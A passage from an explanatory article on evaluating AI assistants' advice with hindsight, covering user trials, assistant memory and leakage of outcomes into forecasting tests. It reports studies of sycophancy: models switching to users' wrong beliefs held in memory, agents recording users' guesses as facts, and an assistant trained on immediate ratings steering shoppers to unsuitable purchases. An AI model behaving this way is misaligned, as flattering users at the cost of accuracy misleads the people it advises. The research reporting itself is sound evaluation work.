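The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with one of two trained assistants. Participants gave a first rating after deciding whether to buy. Those who bought something then learned whether it met their requirements, and everyone gave a second rating. Buyers could also return the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

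| Measure | Assistant trained on immediate ratings | Assistant trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

A purchase that lacked the required feature scored −1 for actual benefit, and buying nothing scored 0. A suitable purchase scored up to 1, depending on how its price compared with that of the cheapest suitable product. The first ratings barely distinguished the two assistants. For the assistant trained on immediate ratings, they also did not correlate significantly with the shopper's actual benefit.

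Later ratings worked well here because the outcome reflected the quality of the advice. The assistant could look up the product's features when it gave the advice, so a missing feature usually meant that its answer had been false or incomplete. Luck had little effect on the outcome, unlike in the bypass case.

Training also averages over thousands of simulated conversations, so a few lucky results make little difference. A user who rates a single answer months later has no other results to average it with, so luck can distort the rating.

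The experiment used an invented shop with simple requirements and models that are now old. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may miss consequences that play out over many stages. Advice about a career or a long illness would be much harder to simulate than advice about buying a television.

### Whether users can tell that AI helped

Shoppers could easily check whether a product had the feature they wanted. People find it harder to know whether they would have done worse without AI, even after seeing all the results.

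Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, tested whether AI speeds up programmers in a randomized trial for METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well. For each task, a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI. The programmers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI.

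Becker and colleagues calculated the slowdown from the programmers' own reports of how long each task had taken, so the programmers had supplied the evidence of a slowdown without noticing it. They never did the same task both with and without AI, which made the difference hard to see, and their final estimate stayed close to their original prediction.

The slowdown finding is probably out of date. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten programmers from the first trial took 18% less time when they could use AI, and 47 new ones took 4% less, although both results were also compatible with no effect. METR thinks AI probably helped more than these figures suggest, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without it. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks for that reason. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may also have discouraged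 people from taking part.

More recent accounts of large gains are hard to check. In early 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI had increased their speed and the value of their work. The median answer was 3 times for speed, and between 1.4 and 2 times for value across three differently worded questions. People may use AI to quickly do extra tasks that they would otherwise have thought not worth doing, such as building an interactive dashboard for some data.

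Seven respondents gave a figure of ten times or more on at least two of the value questions. METR could look at public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group. METR suspects that knowing about the first trial made its staff more realistic, but they may also have overcorrected or done different kinds of work.

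These studies concern help with programming, and people may be better or worse at judging advice about health or money. But the programmers in the trial had some advantages that most users lack, because they were doing familiar work, with tasks that took two hours on average, and could time themselves. Someone who changes jobs on an assistant's advice may wait years to find out how it went, and will never see what would have happened in the old job.

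### A rule for using outcomes

Outcomes are fair evidence about an assistant when testers decide in advance what will count as success, include every case, and compare the results with what would have happened without the advice. The best way to make that comparison is usually to randomly assign similar people to either get the advice or go without it.

Choosing the measure in advance matters because different measures can give different answers. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) analysed data from 718 firms and found that AI tools increased coding productivity more than software output. With AI agents, the extra code created a bottleneck because colleagues took longer to review it and sent more of it back for changes. Someone who picked a measure after seeing the results could emphasize either the faster coding or the smaller gain in output.

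Testers also have to keep track of people who drop out. In METR's second experiment, one programmer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Comparing only the finished tasks would leave out the work that AI might have helped with most.

As more people refuse to go without AI, testers may have to compare one model with another. METR's pilot *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to work with either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, both made by Anthropic. Each person had eight hours to make a program run faster. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. Because everyone had the same task, nobody could hold back tasks that suited AI. But the pilot had no group without AI, so it measured only how much more Fable 5 helped than Opus 4.6.

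For the tired woman's question, a tester could recruit people with the same complaint and randomly give half of them the assistant and half an ordinary health leaflet. The tester might decide beforehand to count how many had a confirmed explanation and suitable treatment six months later. If the success rate were 60% with the leaflet and 80% with the assistant, the tester would need about 80 people in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the assistant's rate were only 65%, the tester would need nearly 1,500 in each group.

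A single user can't run a trial like that, but before acting on each piece of advice, they could write it down along with what would count as success. After 20 entries, the list would be more reliable than a general impression, and it would include the failures. Even 16 successes out of 20 would not show that the advice helped unless the user had some idea how often things would have gone well without it.

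## What stored memory does when the question is asked again

The woman typed the same question in July as in March, but the assistant's memory may have added to what the model received, for example the diagnosis, a specialist's name or a remark she made in January. A fair retest would include some of these additions and leave out others.

### How assistants remember

An assistant remembers what a user says by keeping notes as ordinary text, without changing the model. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) describes three steps. Memory software extracts short notes from a conversation, retrieves the ones that seem relevant when the user asks something new, and inserts them into the text the model reads before answering. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that some assistants skip retrieval and insert all of a user's notes every time.

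Assistants keep information about users in three main forms. Saved facts are separate notes, such as "user is vegetarian", which the user can usually read and delete one at a time. A profile is a running summary of past chats that may blend old and new information. The third form is the old conversations themselves, which the assistant can search for details it never saved as notes.

According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can use saved memories, a continually updated summary and past chats, as well as files and connected apps such as Gmail. It looks for old information only when doing so seems likely to improve the answer. Memory can also shape its web searches, so a stored diagnosis could influence which pages it reads.

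According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude saves separate topics during a chat and, on paid plans, can also search past conversations. It does not save health topics by default, so the June blood test should be missing from its saved topics unless the woman has changed that setting. A search of past chats might still find the June conversation, because Anthropic describes this exclusion only for saved topics.

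Gemini keeps facts that users ask it to save, according to Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*. Google says the Personal Intelligence feature also lets Gemini use past chats and Google services such as Gmail, Calendar and Drive. Gemini could find an appointment with a thyroid specialist in the woman's calendar even if she had never mentioned it in a chat.

The table shows how the June result could reach the July answer, what the woman could check, and how she could ask without memory.

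| Assistant | How the June result could get in | What she can see | How to ask without memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Saved memories, summary, past chats, files or connected apps | A summary and a list of sources, which may both be incomplete | Temporary chat set to "Unpersonalized" |
| Claude | Search of past chats, or saved topics if she allows health topics | All saved topics, and links to any past chats it used | Incognito chat |
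| Gemini | Saved facts, past chats or connected apps | Saved facts, and a label on answers that use them, which is sometimes wrong | Personal Intelligence switched off for that chat, or a temporary chat |

ChatGPT may still have had information about her thyroid even if its summary doesn't mention it. OpenAI says that the summary leaves out some details and that the sources listed under an answer may not show everything that shaped it. Deleting the June conversation may not remove the information, because in both ChatGPT and Claude, a saved note can remain after the user deletes the chat it came from.

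Anyone following older advice to "use a temporary chat" could now run a ChatGPT retest with memory on. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* said that temporary chats would not use memory. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* now says that users choose, before sending the first message, between "Personalized", which can use existing memories, and "Unpersonalized", which leaves out memory, custom instructions and plugins. The change dates from late August 2026, according to Zahn (2026) in *ChatGPT*, a news item on Notebookcheck. Claude's incognito chats do not use existing memory, according to Anthropic, and Gemini's temporary chats leave out personalised responses and connected apps, according to Android Authority.

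Programmers can also send questions to a model through an API, a connection that lets one program use another. In a stateless API call, the model receives only what the program sends it that time. This keeps out the June diagnosis, but also anything useful the woman told the assistant before March. The call usually also lacks the instructions and tools that the company builds into its app, so memory may not be the reason if the API and the app give different answers.

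### Four ways memory changes a retest

The simplest problem is a note containing the outcome itself, such as the woman's diagnosis.

Deleting that note may still leave clues. The assistant might have stored that she sees an endocrinologist (a doctor who treats hormone problems) or takes levothyroxine (a common thyroid medicine). A model could easily guess the diagnosis from these notes, though neither states it. Clues are harder to remove than a note that states the outcome because the person checking the notes has to recognise what they imply.

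Memory can also contain the user's own belief, which the model may repeat whether or not it is true. Suppose the woman told the assistant in April that she thought mould in her flat was making her tired. If the July answer put mould first, the retest would make the assistant look worse than it was in March. If she had correctly guessed that the cause was her thyroid, the assistant's tendency to agree with her would look like skill at diagnosis.

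Other notes are background the assistant already had in March. If it had stored her January remark about always being cold, a fair retest should include that remark. Removing it would make the July test harder than the original question.

A note belongs in the retest if it dates from before the original answer, whatever its subject. If the woman had mentioned her mould theory in February, it would belong in a test of the March answer, along with any tendency of the assistant to agree with it. If she had not mentioned until May that she felt cold, that remark should be left out. With saved facts, a tester may be able to separate earlier notes from later ones. But a running summary might combine the January remark and the June diagnosis in a single sentence about her thyroid, so the tester couldn't remove the diagnosis without losing the remark.

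### How much answers vary between accounts

*The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (Wang, Ho and Koyejo, 2025) compared answers from real accounts with answers from a stateless API. The researchers recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States, who pasted 13 prompts into their own accounts and copied back the answers. The researchers then sent the same prompts to the same two models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, through the API.

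On all nine prompts that asked for recommendations, the answers varied more between real accounts than between API calls. When the prompt asked for companies, for example, Tesla appeared in 93% of the API answers but only 35% of the answers from real accounts. The other four prompts were test questions, two about medicine and two about ethics. On one of the medical questions, all four possible answers appeared among the accounts.

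But Wang and colleagues chose those four questions because the answers already varied through the API, so we can't infer from them how often an account's memory changes the answer to an ordinary factual question. The apps may also differ from the API in other ways, so memory may not explain the whole difference.

The researchers ran a larger test with 514 knowledge questions and ten simulated users, each given either a history of someone's past chats or a short personal profile. On 23% of the questions, GPT-4o mini with a chat history gave at least one answer that had not appeared in ten runs without any history. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower for the simulated users than in any of its runs without added information. Memory can therefore make a retest look worse even if the memory contains nothing about the case.

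### When the model agrees with the user

Researchers call it sycophancy when a model tells users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Several studies have tested whether memory makes it worse.

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) collected two weeks of chatbot conversations from 38 students at American colleges. The students asked whatever they would normally ask an AI, sending an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then used a language model to condense each student's chats into a memory profile.

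The researchers gave five models ten personal dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum, such as whether the writer had been wrong not to react more enthusiastically. Forum members had judged the writer wrong in all ten. They counted a model's answer as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong. The changes in the table are in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with memory profile | Change with full conversations |
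|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +45 | +12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +33 | +2 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +16 | +4 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | No significant change | +25 |

In three of the models, a short profile increased agreement far more than the conversations it came from. Jain and colleagues had paired each profile with an instruction to personalise the answer, and they suspect the instruction mattered more than the information about the user. The companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini write their own instructions, so the effect in those apps could be larger or smaller.

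Giving a model information about the user does not always make it more agreeable, and can make its answers more supportive but also more likely to challenge the user's assumptions. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, gave nine models invented descriptions of users, including details such as age, job and personality. Another model compared each answer with one written without the description. On 250 requests for personal advice, it judged the personalised answer more emotionally supportive 66% of the time, but more accepting of the user's framing of the problem only 27% of the time.

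Kelley and Riedl also used 250 posts from the same kind of forum as Jain and colleagues, again choosing ones in which the writer was at fault. The descriptions made no consistent difference to how much blame the models assigned. The results may differ because Kelley and Riedl used mostly different models and did not tell them how to use the descriptions. The descriptions did make models more open to the user's side in debates, but had no systematic effect on factual questions.

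A diagnosis is closer to a factual question than to a Reddit dilemma, so the study by Bensal and colleagues is more useful here. Their benchmark, MIST, has 398 questions on science and medicine and 200 moral dilemmas. For each question or dilemma, they generated a conversation in which a simulated user expresses a mistaken belief. One user, for instance, thinks a normal knee bends to at most 115 degrees, when the correct answer is 135. The researchers then asked the question with no history, with the full conversation, or with notes from one of three commercial memory tools (Mem0, MemOS and Zep).

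On science and medicine, the notes barely lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy, which was 87.9% with no history and about 86% with notes from any of the three tools. On the moral dilemmas, its accuracy fell from 94.8% with no history to 89.7% with the full conversation and 55.7% with Mem0's notes. The last figure is barely better than guessing, since each dilemma had only two possible answers. On the same dilemmas, Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched from a right answer to the user's wrong one in 1.6% of cases when it could read the full conversation, and in 40.2% with Mem0's notes.

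The notes seem to do more damage than the conversation because they leave out the assistant's side. Mem0 and MemOS build their notes mainly from what the user wrote, so a note can preserve a mistaken belief without the assistant's objection to it. When Bensal and colleagues replaced Mem0's notes with a summary of both sides, GPT-5.2's rate of switching on the moral dilemmas fell from 41.0% to 12.8%. They did not test the memory systems built into ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

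Pulipaka and colleagues report a much worse figure. In 200 of their cases, the user's stored beliefs should have had no effect on the answer, but the median failure rate across 18 models was 97%. GPT-5.2 did best, failing in 59% of cases. These rates don't represent everyday use, because the researchers searched for cases that would make models fail and counted a case as a failure if the belief influenced even one of three answers.

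They also wrote 100 cases in which memory should help, such as recalling a preference the user had stated earlier. GPT-5.2, the model that best resisted unhelpful memories, failed to make full use of the relevant memories in 23% of these cases, compared with 2% for Claude Opus 4.5.

This trade-off was much clearer in a test where the researchers passed on only memories close enough in meaning to the question. The strictest filter cut the average rate of sycophancy failures from 88% to 14%, but it raised the rate of failures to use helpful memories from 20% to 97%. Someone cleaning up an assistant's memory for a retest could have the same trouble, since a filter strict enough to remove the name of the woman's specialist might also remove her January remark about the cold.

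### When the notes themselves are wrong

An assistant can distort a user's claim when it writes it down, though the studies so far treat its notes as a fair record of what the user said. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with personal agents, which carry out tasks and choose what to store. The study ran 1,600 tasks with 16 models in two agent programs. In each task, a simulated user made a doubtful claim in one chat, then asked related questions in a new chat without repeating it. The agent could carry the claim over only in its notes.

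When the agent had saved the claim, its later answers relied on it 68.1% of the time by the researchers' main measure, compared with 35.6% when it had not. The newest models had lower rates, 40.8% and 16.8%, but still relied on the claim more than twice as often when they had saved it. This comparison may exaggerate the effect of saving the claim, because an agent may be more likely to save a claim it already finds convincing. An experiment with one model, MiniMax-M3, avoids that problem. Strongly instructing the agent not to save the claim cut the failure rate from 35.3% to 29.3% in one program and from 36.5% to 29.9% in the other.

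In 38.8% of runs, the saved note gave the claim more authority than the user did. One agent turned a user's opinion about tidying into a statement about the user's background and philosophy. In the same way, "I wonder if it's my thyroid" could become "has a thyroid condition". A reviewer who found that note might think the assistant had known the diagnosis before any doctor did.

Asking an agent to correct a saved claim doesn't reliably remove it from the agent's notes. Mao and colleagues had a simulated user ask twice for a saved claim to be corrected or deleted. The agent relied on the claim less often in later answers, but about three quarters of the saved claims were still in the notes. It is safer to check the stored notes before a retest.

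### Whether memory makes an assistant look more skilled

In most of these results, memory changed the assistant's answers or made them worse. When the outcome is already known, the more obvious worry is that memory will make the assistant look better than it was.

One part of MIST comes close to measuring how stored memory affects the answer when a question is asked again. Bensal and colleagues gave the simulated user a correct belief and looked at the questions GPT-5.2 had originally answered wrongly. With the correct belief in memory, the model switched to the right answer on 38% to 43% of the science and medicine questions and 72% to 87% of the moral dilemmas.

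The effect on a retest depends on which questions people repeat. GPT-5.2 answered about 88% of the science and medicine questions correctly, so fixing 40% of its mistakes would raise its overall score by only about five points. But someone who repeated only the questions it got wrong would see it answer about 40% of them correctly, and might conclude that it had improved a great deal. It might have answered some of those correctly on a second try anyway.

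A confirmed diagnosis is also stronger evidence than a user's opinion, so it would probably change more answers than these beliefs did. Bensal and colleagues did not test that. None of the studies described here took real past cases, put the eventual outcomes into an assistant's memory and measured how much its answers improved. The woman has good reason to distrust the July answer, but she can't use these studies' published figures to work out how much of its success came from memory.

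### The case for testing with memory on

Wang and colleagues argue that testing a model with memory turned off can give a misleading picture of what users get. In their example, a tutoring model seems safe for children when tested without memory, but might become less accurate or less safe as it builds up a history with a child. They want testers to simulate users with histories, and companies to give researchers anonymised or realistic synthetic profiles.

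There is good evidence for leaving memory on when the question is asked again. In Cahyono's experiment, a remembered preference for short answers led assistants to leave out critical information, and the experiment would have found nothing with memory off. Memory is also supposed to improve advice, and an assistant that remembers a user's allergy should get credit for it.

This is a strong argument about how an assistant performs today. If the woman wants to know whether to keep using hers, she should try it on new questions with memory on, because that is how she will use it. But the argument doesn't justify repeating the March question with July's memory, which includes a blood test from June. If memory is part of the product, a test of the March answer has to use only what the assistant had stored by then.

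| What she wants to know | Which memory to use |
|---|---|
| Was the March answer good for what the assistant could know? | What it had stored on that day in March |
| Does the assistant give her good advice now? | What it has stored now, with new questions |
| How good is the model without any notes about her? | None |

Asking the March question again with an empty memory can make the assistant look better or worse than it was, so it isn't automatically the cautious choice. The assistant would look worse if it had stored her remark about the cold in March and no longer had it for the retest. It might look better if it had stored that she likes short answers, because without that note the new answer could include a warning that the March answer left out.

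The memory as it stood in March is often hard to recover because the assistant has kept updating it. OpenAI says some ChatGPT users have version history for saved memories, and Anthropic includes Claude's memory in data exports. An export made in March could show what was stored then, but few people would think to make one on the day they ask why they are tired.

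## How to detect that the outcome reached the model, and how much it helped

Turning off memory would keep the woman's blood test out of a retest, but later information can still get in through the model's training data or a live web search. Both matter for advice about public events, though not much for a private blood test. Suppose a man asked an assistant in March whether to fix his mortgage rate, and interest rates rose in June. A model trained that autumn may have learned about the rise from news coverage, and a web search would find it.

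Most research on these two routes comes from forecasting. Testing how well language models predict future events takes months, so researchers often use backtesting, which means asking about past events as if from an earlier date. They usually grade the answers with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

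### What a training cutoff guarantees

Choosing a model whose training cutoff falls before the event reduces the risk that its training data included the outcome. According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, companies publish cutoffs to tell users when answers may be out of date, and a model may still have information about some later events. One version of GPT-4o, with a stated cutoff of October 2023, answered that it had no record of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When the instructions gave its cutoff as November 2023, it correctly dated the meeting to 15 November. The date may have been a guess, because in October the press had already discussed a November visit.

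A model's release date is a firmer limit, since companies rarely change a model after releasing it under a version name. But the instructions a company adds to its app can contain later news. The instructions in Claude's app for a model with a November 2024 cutoff reportedly included Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025.

A model can sometimes work out an answer just from knowing when the test takes place. In 2021, someone could have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. A model that gets this question in 2025 and knows the tester already has the answer can infer that the answer is no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026.

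### Telling the model to forget

If the training data may contain the outcome, a tester might tell the model to ignore everything after a certain date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested this on nine models with about 470 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. About 200 of the questions resolved before every model's training cutoff, so the models could have learned the answers. The rest resolved after every cutoff. The researchers told the models to use only knowledge from before January 2023, earlier than any of the outcomes. If the instruction worked, the models should have done equally well on both sets.

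The models did better on the earlier questions. The instruction closed 48% of the gap between the two sets. It worked best on business questions, where it closed 91% of the gap, and worst on politics and geopolitics, where it closed 33%. Li and colleagues suspect that knowledge of heavily reported events, such as elections, is harder to suppress. If so, the instruction would fail most often on the events people are most likely to ask about.

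The later questions don't seem to have been harder. Human forecasters on Metaculus had Brier scores of 0.232 on the earlier set and 0.243 on the later one. Li and colleagues also compared two models on questions that resolved in the last quarter of 2024, after GPT-5.1's cutoff but, by their dating, before DeepSeek-V3.2's. DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, although the two did about equally well on questions whose outcomes could not have been in either model's training data. DeepSeek's later training would also have given it more background news from 2024, so remembered outcomes may not explain the whole difference. The instruction failed in either case, because it had ruled out using both kinds of knowledge.

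Reading a model's reasoning does not reliably show whether the outcome reached it. The leak is sometimes easy to see. When asked whether a new country would join NATO in 2023, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 100% and cited ratifications that should not have been available to it. But when Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 4% chance of a lasting ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine by the start of 2024, it cited only how rarely such ceasefires happen, which a forecaster in 2022 could also have done.

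When Li and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning, 98.8% of the explanations from models trained specifically to reason did not refer to later events, compared with 98.2% for the other models. But the reasoning models had a larger gap between earlier and later questions, 0.097 against 0.067. A retest that begins "answer as if it were March" could therefore produce a careful explanation that mentions nothing after March and still benefits from information about June.

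### Four versions of the same question

Another approach is to change what the model can tell about the date and see whether its answers change. *HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) gave 15 models economic data for individual months since 2005, using the figures available at the time, without later revisions. It asked the models for investment ideas, each with a prediction of whether prices would rise or fall. Each month appeared in four versions.

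| Version | What the model sees | What it helps to isolate |
|---|---|---|
| Date shown | Economic data, the date and other details that identify the period | Compared with "date only", the effect of the other details |
| Date only | Economic data and the date | Compared with "date hidden", the effect of the date itself |
| Date hidden | Economic data without the date or identifying details | How the model responds to the data |
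| Wrong date | The same data with a date 66 months away | Whether the model's pessimism follows the false date or the data |

Jia measured how much more often a model predicted falls in 11 crisis months, such as those around the 2008 financial crisis, than in 36 calm ones. Some increase is reasonable, because the economic data look worse in a crisis. But if adding the date leads the model to predict falls in crisis months even more often, the model must be using something it learned about the period.

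Putting false dates on the data is a stricter test. When Jia put crisis dates on data from other months, Claude Haiku 4.5's answers about those months became pessimistic instead. The gap between its answers for crisis and calm months was 49.5 percentage points larger when Jia sorted the months by false date than by true date. Showing the date and falsifying it both had significant effects in 10 of the 11 models from 2025 and 2026, and in none of the three 2024 models for which Jia could measure them.

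Most tests of this kind compare only two versions, with the date shown or hidden, so testers can attribute the effect to the wrong cause. For GPT-5.4-mini, the date alone widened the gap by 14.4 points, and the other details widened it by another 19.4. With only two versions, a tester would have attributed all 33.8 points to the date. Removing only the date would still have left more than half of the effect in place.

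These tests show that a model is using knowledge of a period, but that knowledge may not include the exact outcome. Hiding the date doesn't remove the knowledge, and some models can work out the date from the data. The results also depend on technical settings. Running Qwen3.6-27B at a different numerical precision cut the measured effect of the date from 19.3 points to 5.6.

Jia also gave the models only a date and asked what had happened next, to see where their useful knowledge ended. Seven models had both a measurable limit and an official cutoff. Their knowledge faded three to eight months before the cutoff in five cases, at the cutoff in one, and a month after it in one. A model's reliable recall can therefore end before its official cutoff, even though the model may still know isolated facts from after that date.

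### What a web search lets in

A model whose training data predates the outcome can still find it by searching the web, and restricting the search to old pages doesn't reliably prevent this. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) searched Google for pages related to 393 resolved forecasting questions, limiting results to dates before each question opened. They collected about 100 pages per question and used a language model to check them for later information. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained a strong clue to the outcome, and for 41%, at least one page gave the answer. On DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%. An assistant that reads only five pages would encounter fewer leaks, but it still couldn't identify which pages to avoid.

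Some leaks came from pages that had changed since publication. A page supposedly last updated in 2020 mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023. Others came from material around an article. A 2016 page about North Korea, for example, linked to news of a missile launch in December 2023. The absence of an event can also reveal an answer. One search about a possible war between the United States and Iran returned a timeline of the conflict up to 2025 that listed no war.

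El Lahib and colleagues then gave a model different sets of pages for 93 questions where at least one page had revealed the answer. With only clean pages, its average Brier score was 0.242, about the same as with no pages. With pages that contained strong clues or the answer, the score was 0.108. The researchers chose these questions because they had leaks, so the average effect over all questions would be smaller.

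A search engine's ranking can also leak the outcome. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* shows that a search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 prominently features the city's virology institute, which became world-famous only during the pandemic. Even if every page in the results were old and unaltered, the selection would still reflect later events.

A search may also find the test itself. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) studied three of Perplexity's search assistants on popular tests of AI ability. For about 3% of the questions, the assistants found a copy of the test with its answers on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share data. Blocking the site lowered accuracy on those questions by about 15%. In the same way, if the tired woman asks her March question again in September with search switched on, the assistant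 may find her August post.

### Tracing the leak through an explanation

A leaked fact may appear in an answer without affecting its conclusion, so a tester may want to measure each one's effect. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, break a model's explanation into separate claims and find when each claim first became public. They then rerun the model with different combinations of the claims to see how much each one improves the prediction.

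They divide the credit with Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages what each claim adds over every order in which the claims could appear. Suppose an assistant's mortgage advice, given in March, rests on two claims: that inflation was rising in February, and that the central bank raised rates in June. The February claim alone improves the prediction by 0.2, the June claim alone by 0.5, and both together by 0.6. The February claim adds 0.2 if it comes first and 0.1 if it comes second, an average of 0.15. The June claim adds 0.5 or 0.4, an average of 0.45. Only the June claim describes something that happened after the advice, so the leaked share is 0.45 out of 0.60, or 75%.

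Zhang and colleagues applied this to three models and 2,769 questions, some resolved before every model's cutoff and some after. The table gives the range of leaked shares across the three models.

| Method | Resolved before every cutoff | Resolved after every cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to respect the date | 1.0–5.2% | 0.2–0.6% |
| Instruction plus date-filtered search | 4.7–13.1% | 16.7–18.5% |
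| Search plus a check of every claim | 0.8–1.8% | 2.7–4.2% |

The models could not have learned the answers to the later questions in training, so the 17% to 18% in the middle row must come almost entirely from search. The last row shows TimeSPEC, which removes claims that are too recent, searches again and writes the final answer only from the claims that pass. TimeSPEC lowered accuracy only slightly. For Qwen3.5-35B, accuracy on the earlier questions was 80.5% with the instruction alone, 85.4% with search and 83.9% with TimeSPEC.

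This method examines only what the model writes. Li and colleagues found that a model can use knowledge of an outcome without mentioning it, so the figures in the first row may be too low. A leaked claim in an explanation is good evidence of leakage, but its absence is only weak evidence that nothing leaked.

### Enforcing a date

Testers who want to keep search on need more than a date filter. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a system that filters pages by date, uses a language model to screen the remaining pages, limits other tools to data from before the cutoff date, and blocks the websites that publish the answers.

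*OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) also controls what the model could have learned in training. It uses a question only if the model's recorded training cutoff falls before the date from which the model has to answer. It limits searches to results up to that date, and a second model removes any that contain later information. The second model isn't given the question or the answer, so it can't filter results by whether they would help.

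Ma and colleagues gave four models the same 300 questions with and without this screening. With only the date filter, the models scored 12.7 to 16.4 points higher out of 100. The best and worst of the 27 model setups in the main comparison were only 11 points apart, so a lax date filter could matter more than the choice of model.

The screening kept only 40% to 43% of the search results and also discarded some that a forecaster could properly have used, such as schedules of future events. Leakage therefore doesn't account for all of the difference in scores. In a separate check of 10,000 results that had passed the screening, 137 still contained facts from after the date.

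Training can also teach a model to avoid evidence that is too recent. In *TEMPO* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026), two Qwen models wrote several answers to each training question and listed the date of every piece of evidence. If any answer in the group used evidence that was too recent, the models earned more reward for using less of it. They earned reward for accuracy only when no answer in the group used such evidence. The share of claims that relied on it fell from 2–13% to 0.6–3.7%.

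TEMPO works only on models that outsiders can retrain, and its leakage figures again depend on the evidence the model lists. It is also less useful for judging past advice than for forecasting research, because the retrained model is not the one that gave the advice. A good answer from it would reveal little about the original assistant's advice.

### Why comparing scores before and after the cutoff fails

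A common test for leakage compares a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff. If the model does better on the earlier events, testers suspect that the answers were in its training data. Zhang and Stadie ran a version of this test on five leading models, using only questions that had resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff. None of these answers could have been in the training data, but four of the five models still did significantly better on the earlier half of the questions.

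The likely reason is recency. A model's legitimate knowledge is most up to date for the months just after its cutoff, so it can forecast them better than later ones without having seen any outcomes. Recency and leakage both depend on the cutoff, and both make a model look better on earlier questions.

Zhang and Stadie proved that forecasts and outcomes alone can't separate a model's honest error from its gain from leakage. The honest error is what the model would have scored using only legitimate information. The observed error is the honest error minus the gain from leakage, and before the cutoff testers see only this difference. After the cutoff there is no leakage, so the observed error is the honest error.

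Suppose a model's average Brier score is 0.15 on questions before its cutoff and 0.20 on questions after it. Without leakage, its score on the earlier questions might still be 0.15, if fresher knowledge explains the whole difference. It might be 0.20, if leakage explains the difference, or 0.30, if the earlier questions were unusually hard and leakage lowered the score by 0.15. Because a Brier score can't exceed 1, leakage could have lowered the score by anything from 0 to 0.85. Adding questions would make the 0.15 estimate more precise but would not narrow that range.

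The same reasoning applies when a model does equally well on questions from before and after its cutoff. Equal scores don't show that a test is free of leakage, because leakage may have raised the scores on a harder set of questions.

### What a known cutoff or a clean model adds

Testers can learn more about leakage if they have information from outside the scores, such as the date of the model's training cutoff. They can then compare errors on events just before and just after that date, a method statisticians call regression discontinuity. The model's knowledge should become outdated gradually as events get further from its training data, but it should remember outcomes only from before the cutoff, so a sudden rise in error at the cutoff suggests leakage. The method measures leakage only near the cutoff and assumes that nothing else changes abruptly on that date.

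Zhang and Stadie found such a jump for GPT-5.5. They compared its answers about past events with forecasts that two related models had made before the outcomes were known. GPT-5.5's advantage over those forecasts fell by 0.078 on the Brier scale at its December 2025 cutoff (95% confidence interval 0.057 to 0.124). A second comparison, against models from other companies, gave a smaller jump of 0.034 that was not statistically significant.

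The other option, called difference-in-differences, is to use a second model as a clean control. The control must not have learned any of the outcomes, and its error must change over time as the tested model's would without leakage. Suppose the tested model's error rises from 0.15 before its cutoff to 0.22 afterwards, while the control's rises from 0.19 to 0.23 on the same questions. The control's rise suggests that time alone accounts for 0.04 of the tested model's 0.07 rise. Leakage accounts for the other 0.03, so the tested model's corrected error on the earlier questions is 0.18 instead of 0.15.

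A poorly chosen control model can make leakage appear where there is none. Zhang and Stadie found no significant leakage in Qwen3.5-35B when they used GPT-5 as the control, but the estimate rose to 0.055 when they used the much weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, because a weak model gains little from fresh knowledge. With GPT-5 as the control, none of the five models they tested showed significant leakage, although the test could easily have missed effects smaller than about 0.05 to 0.10.

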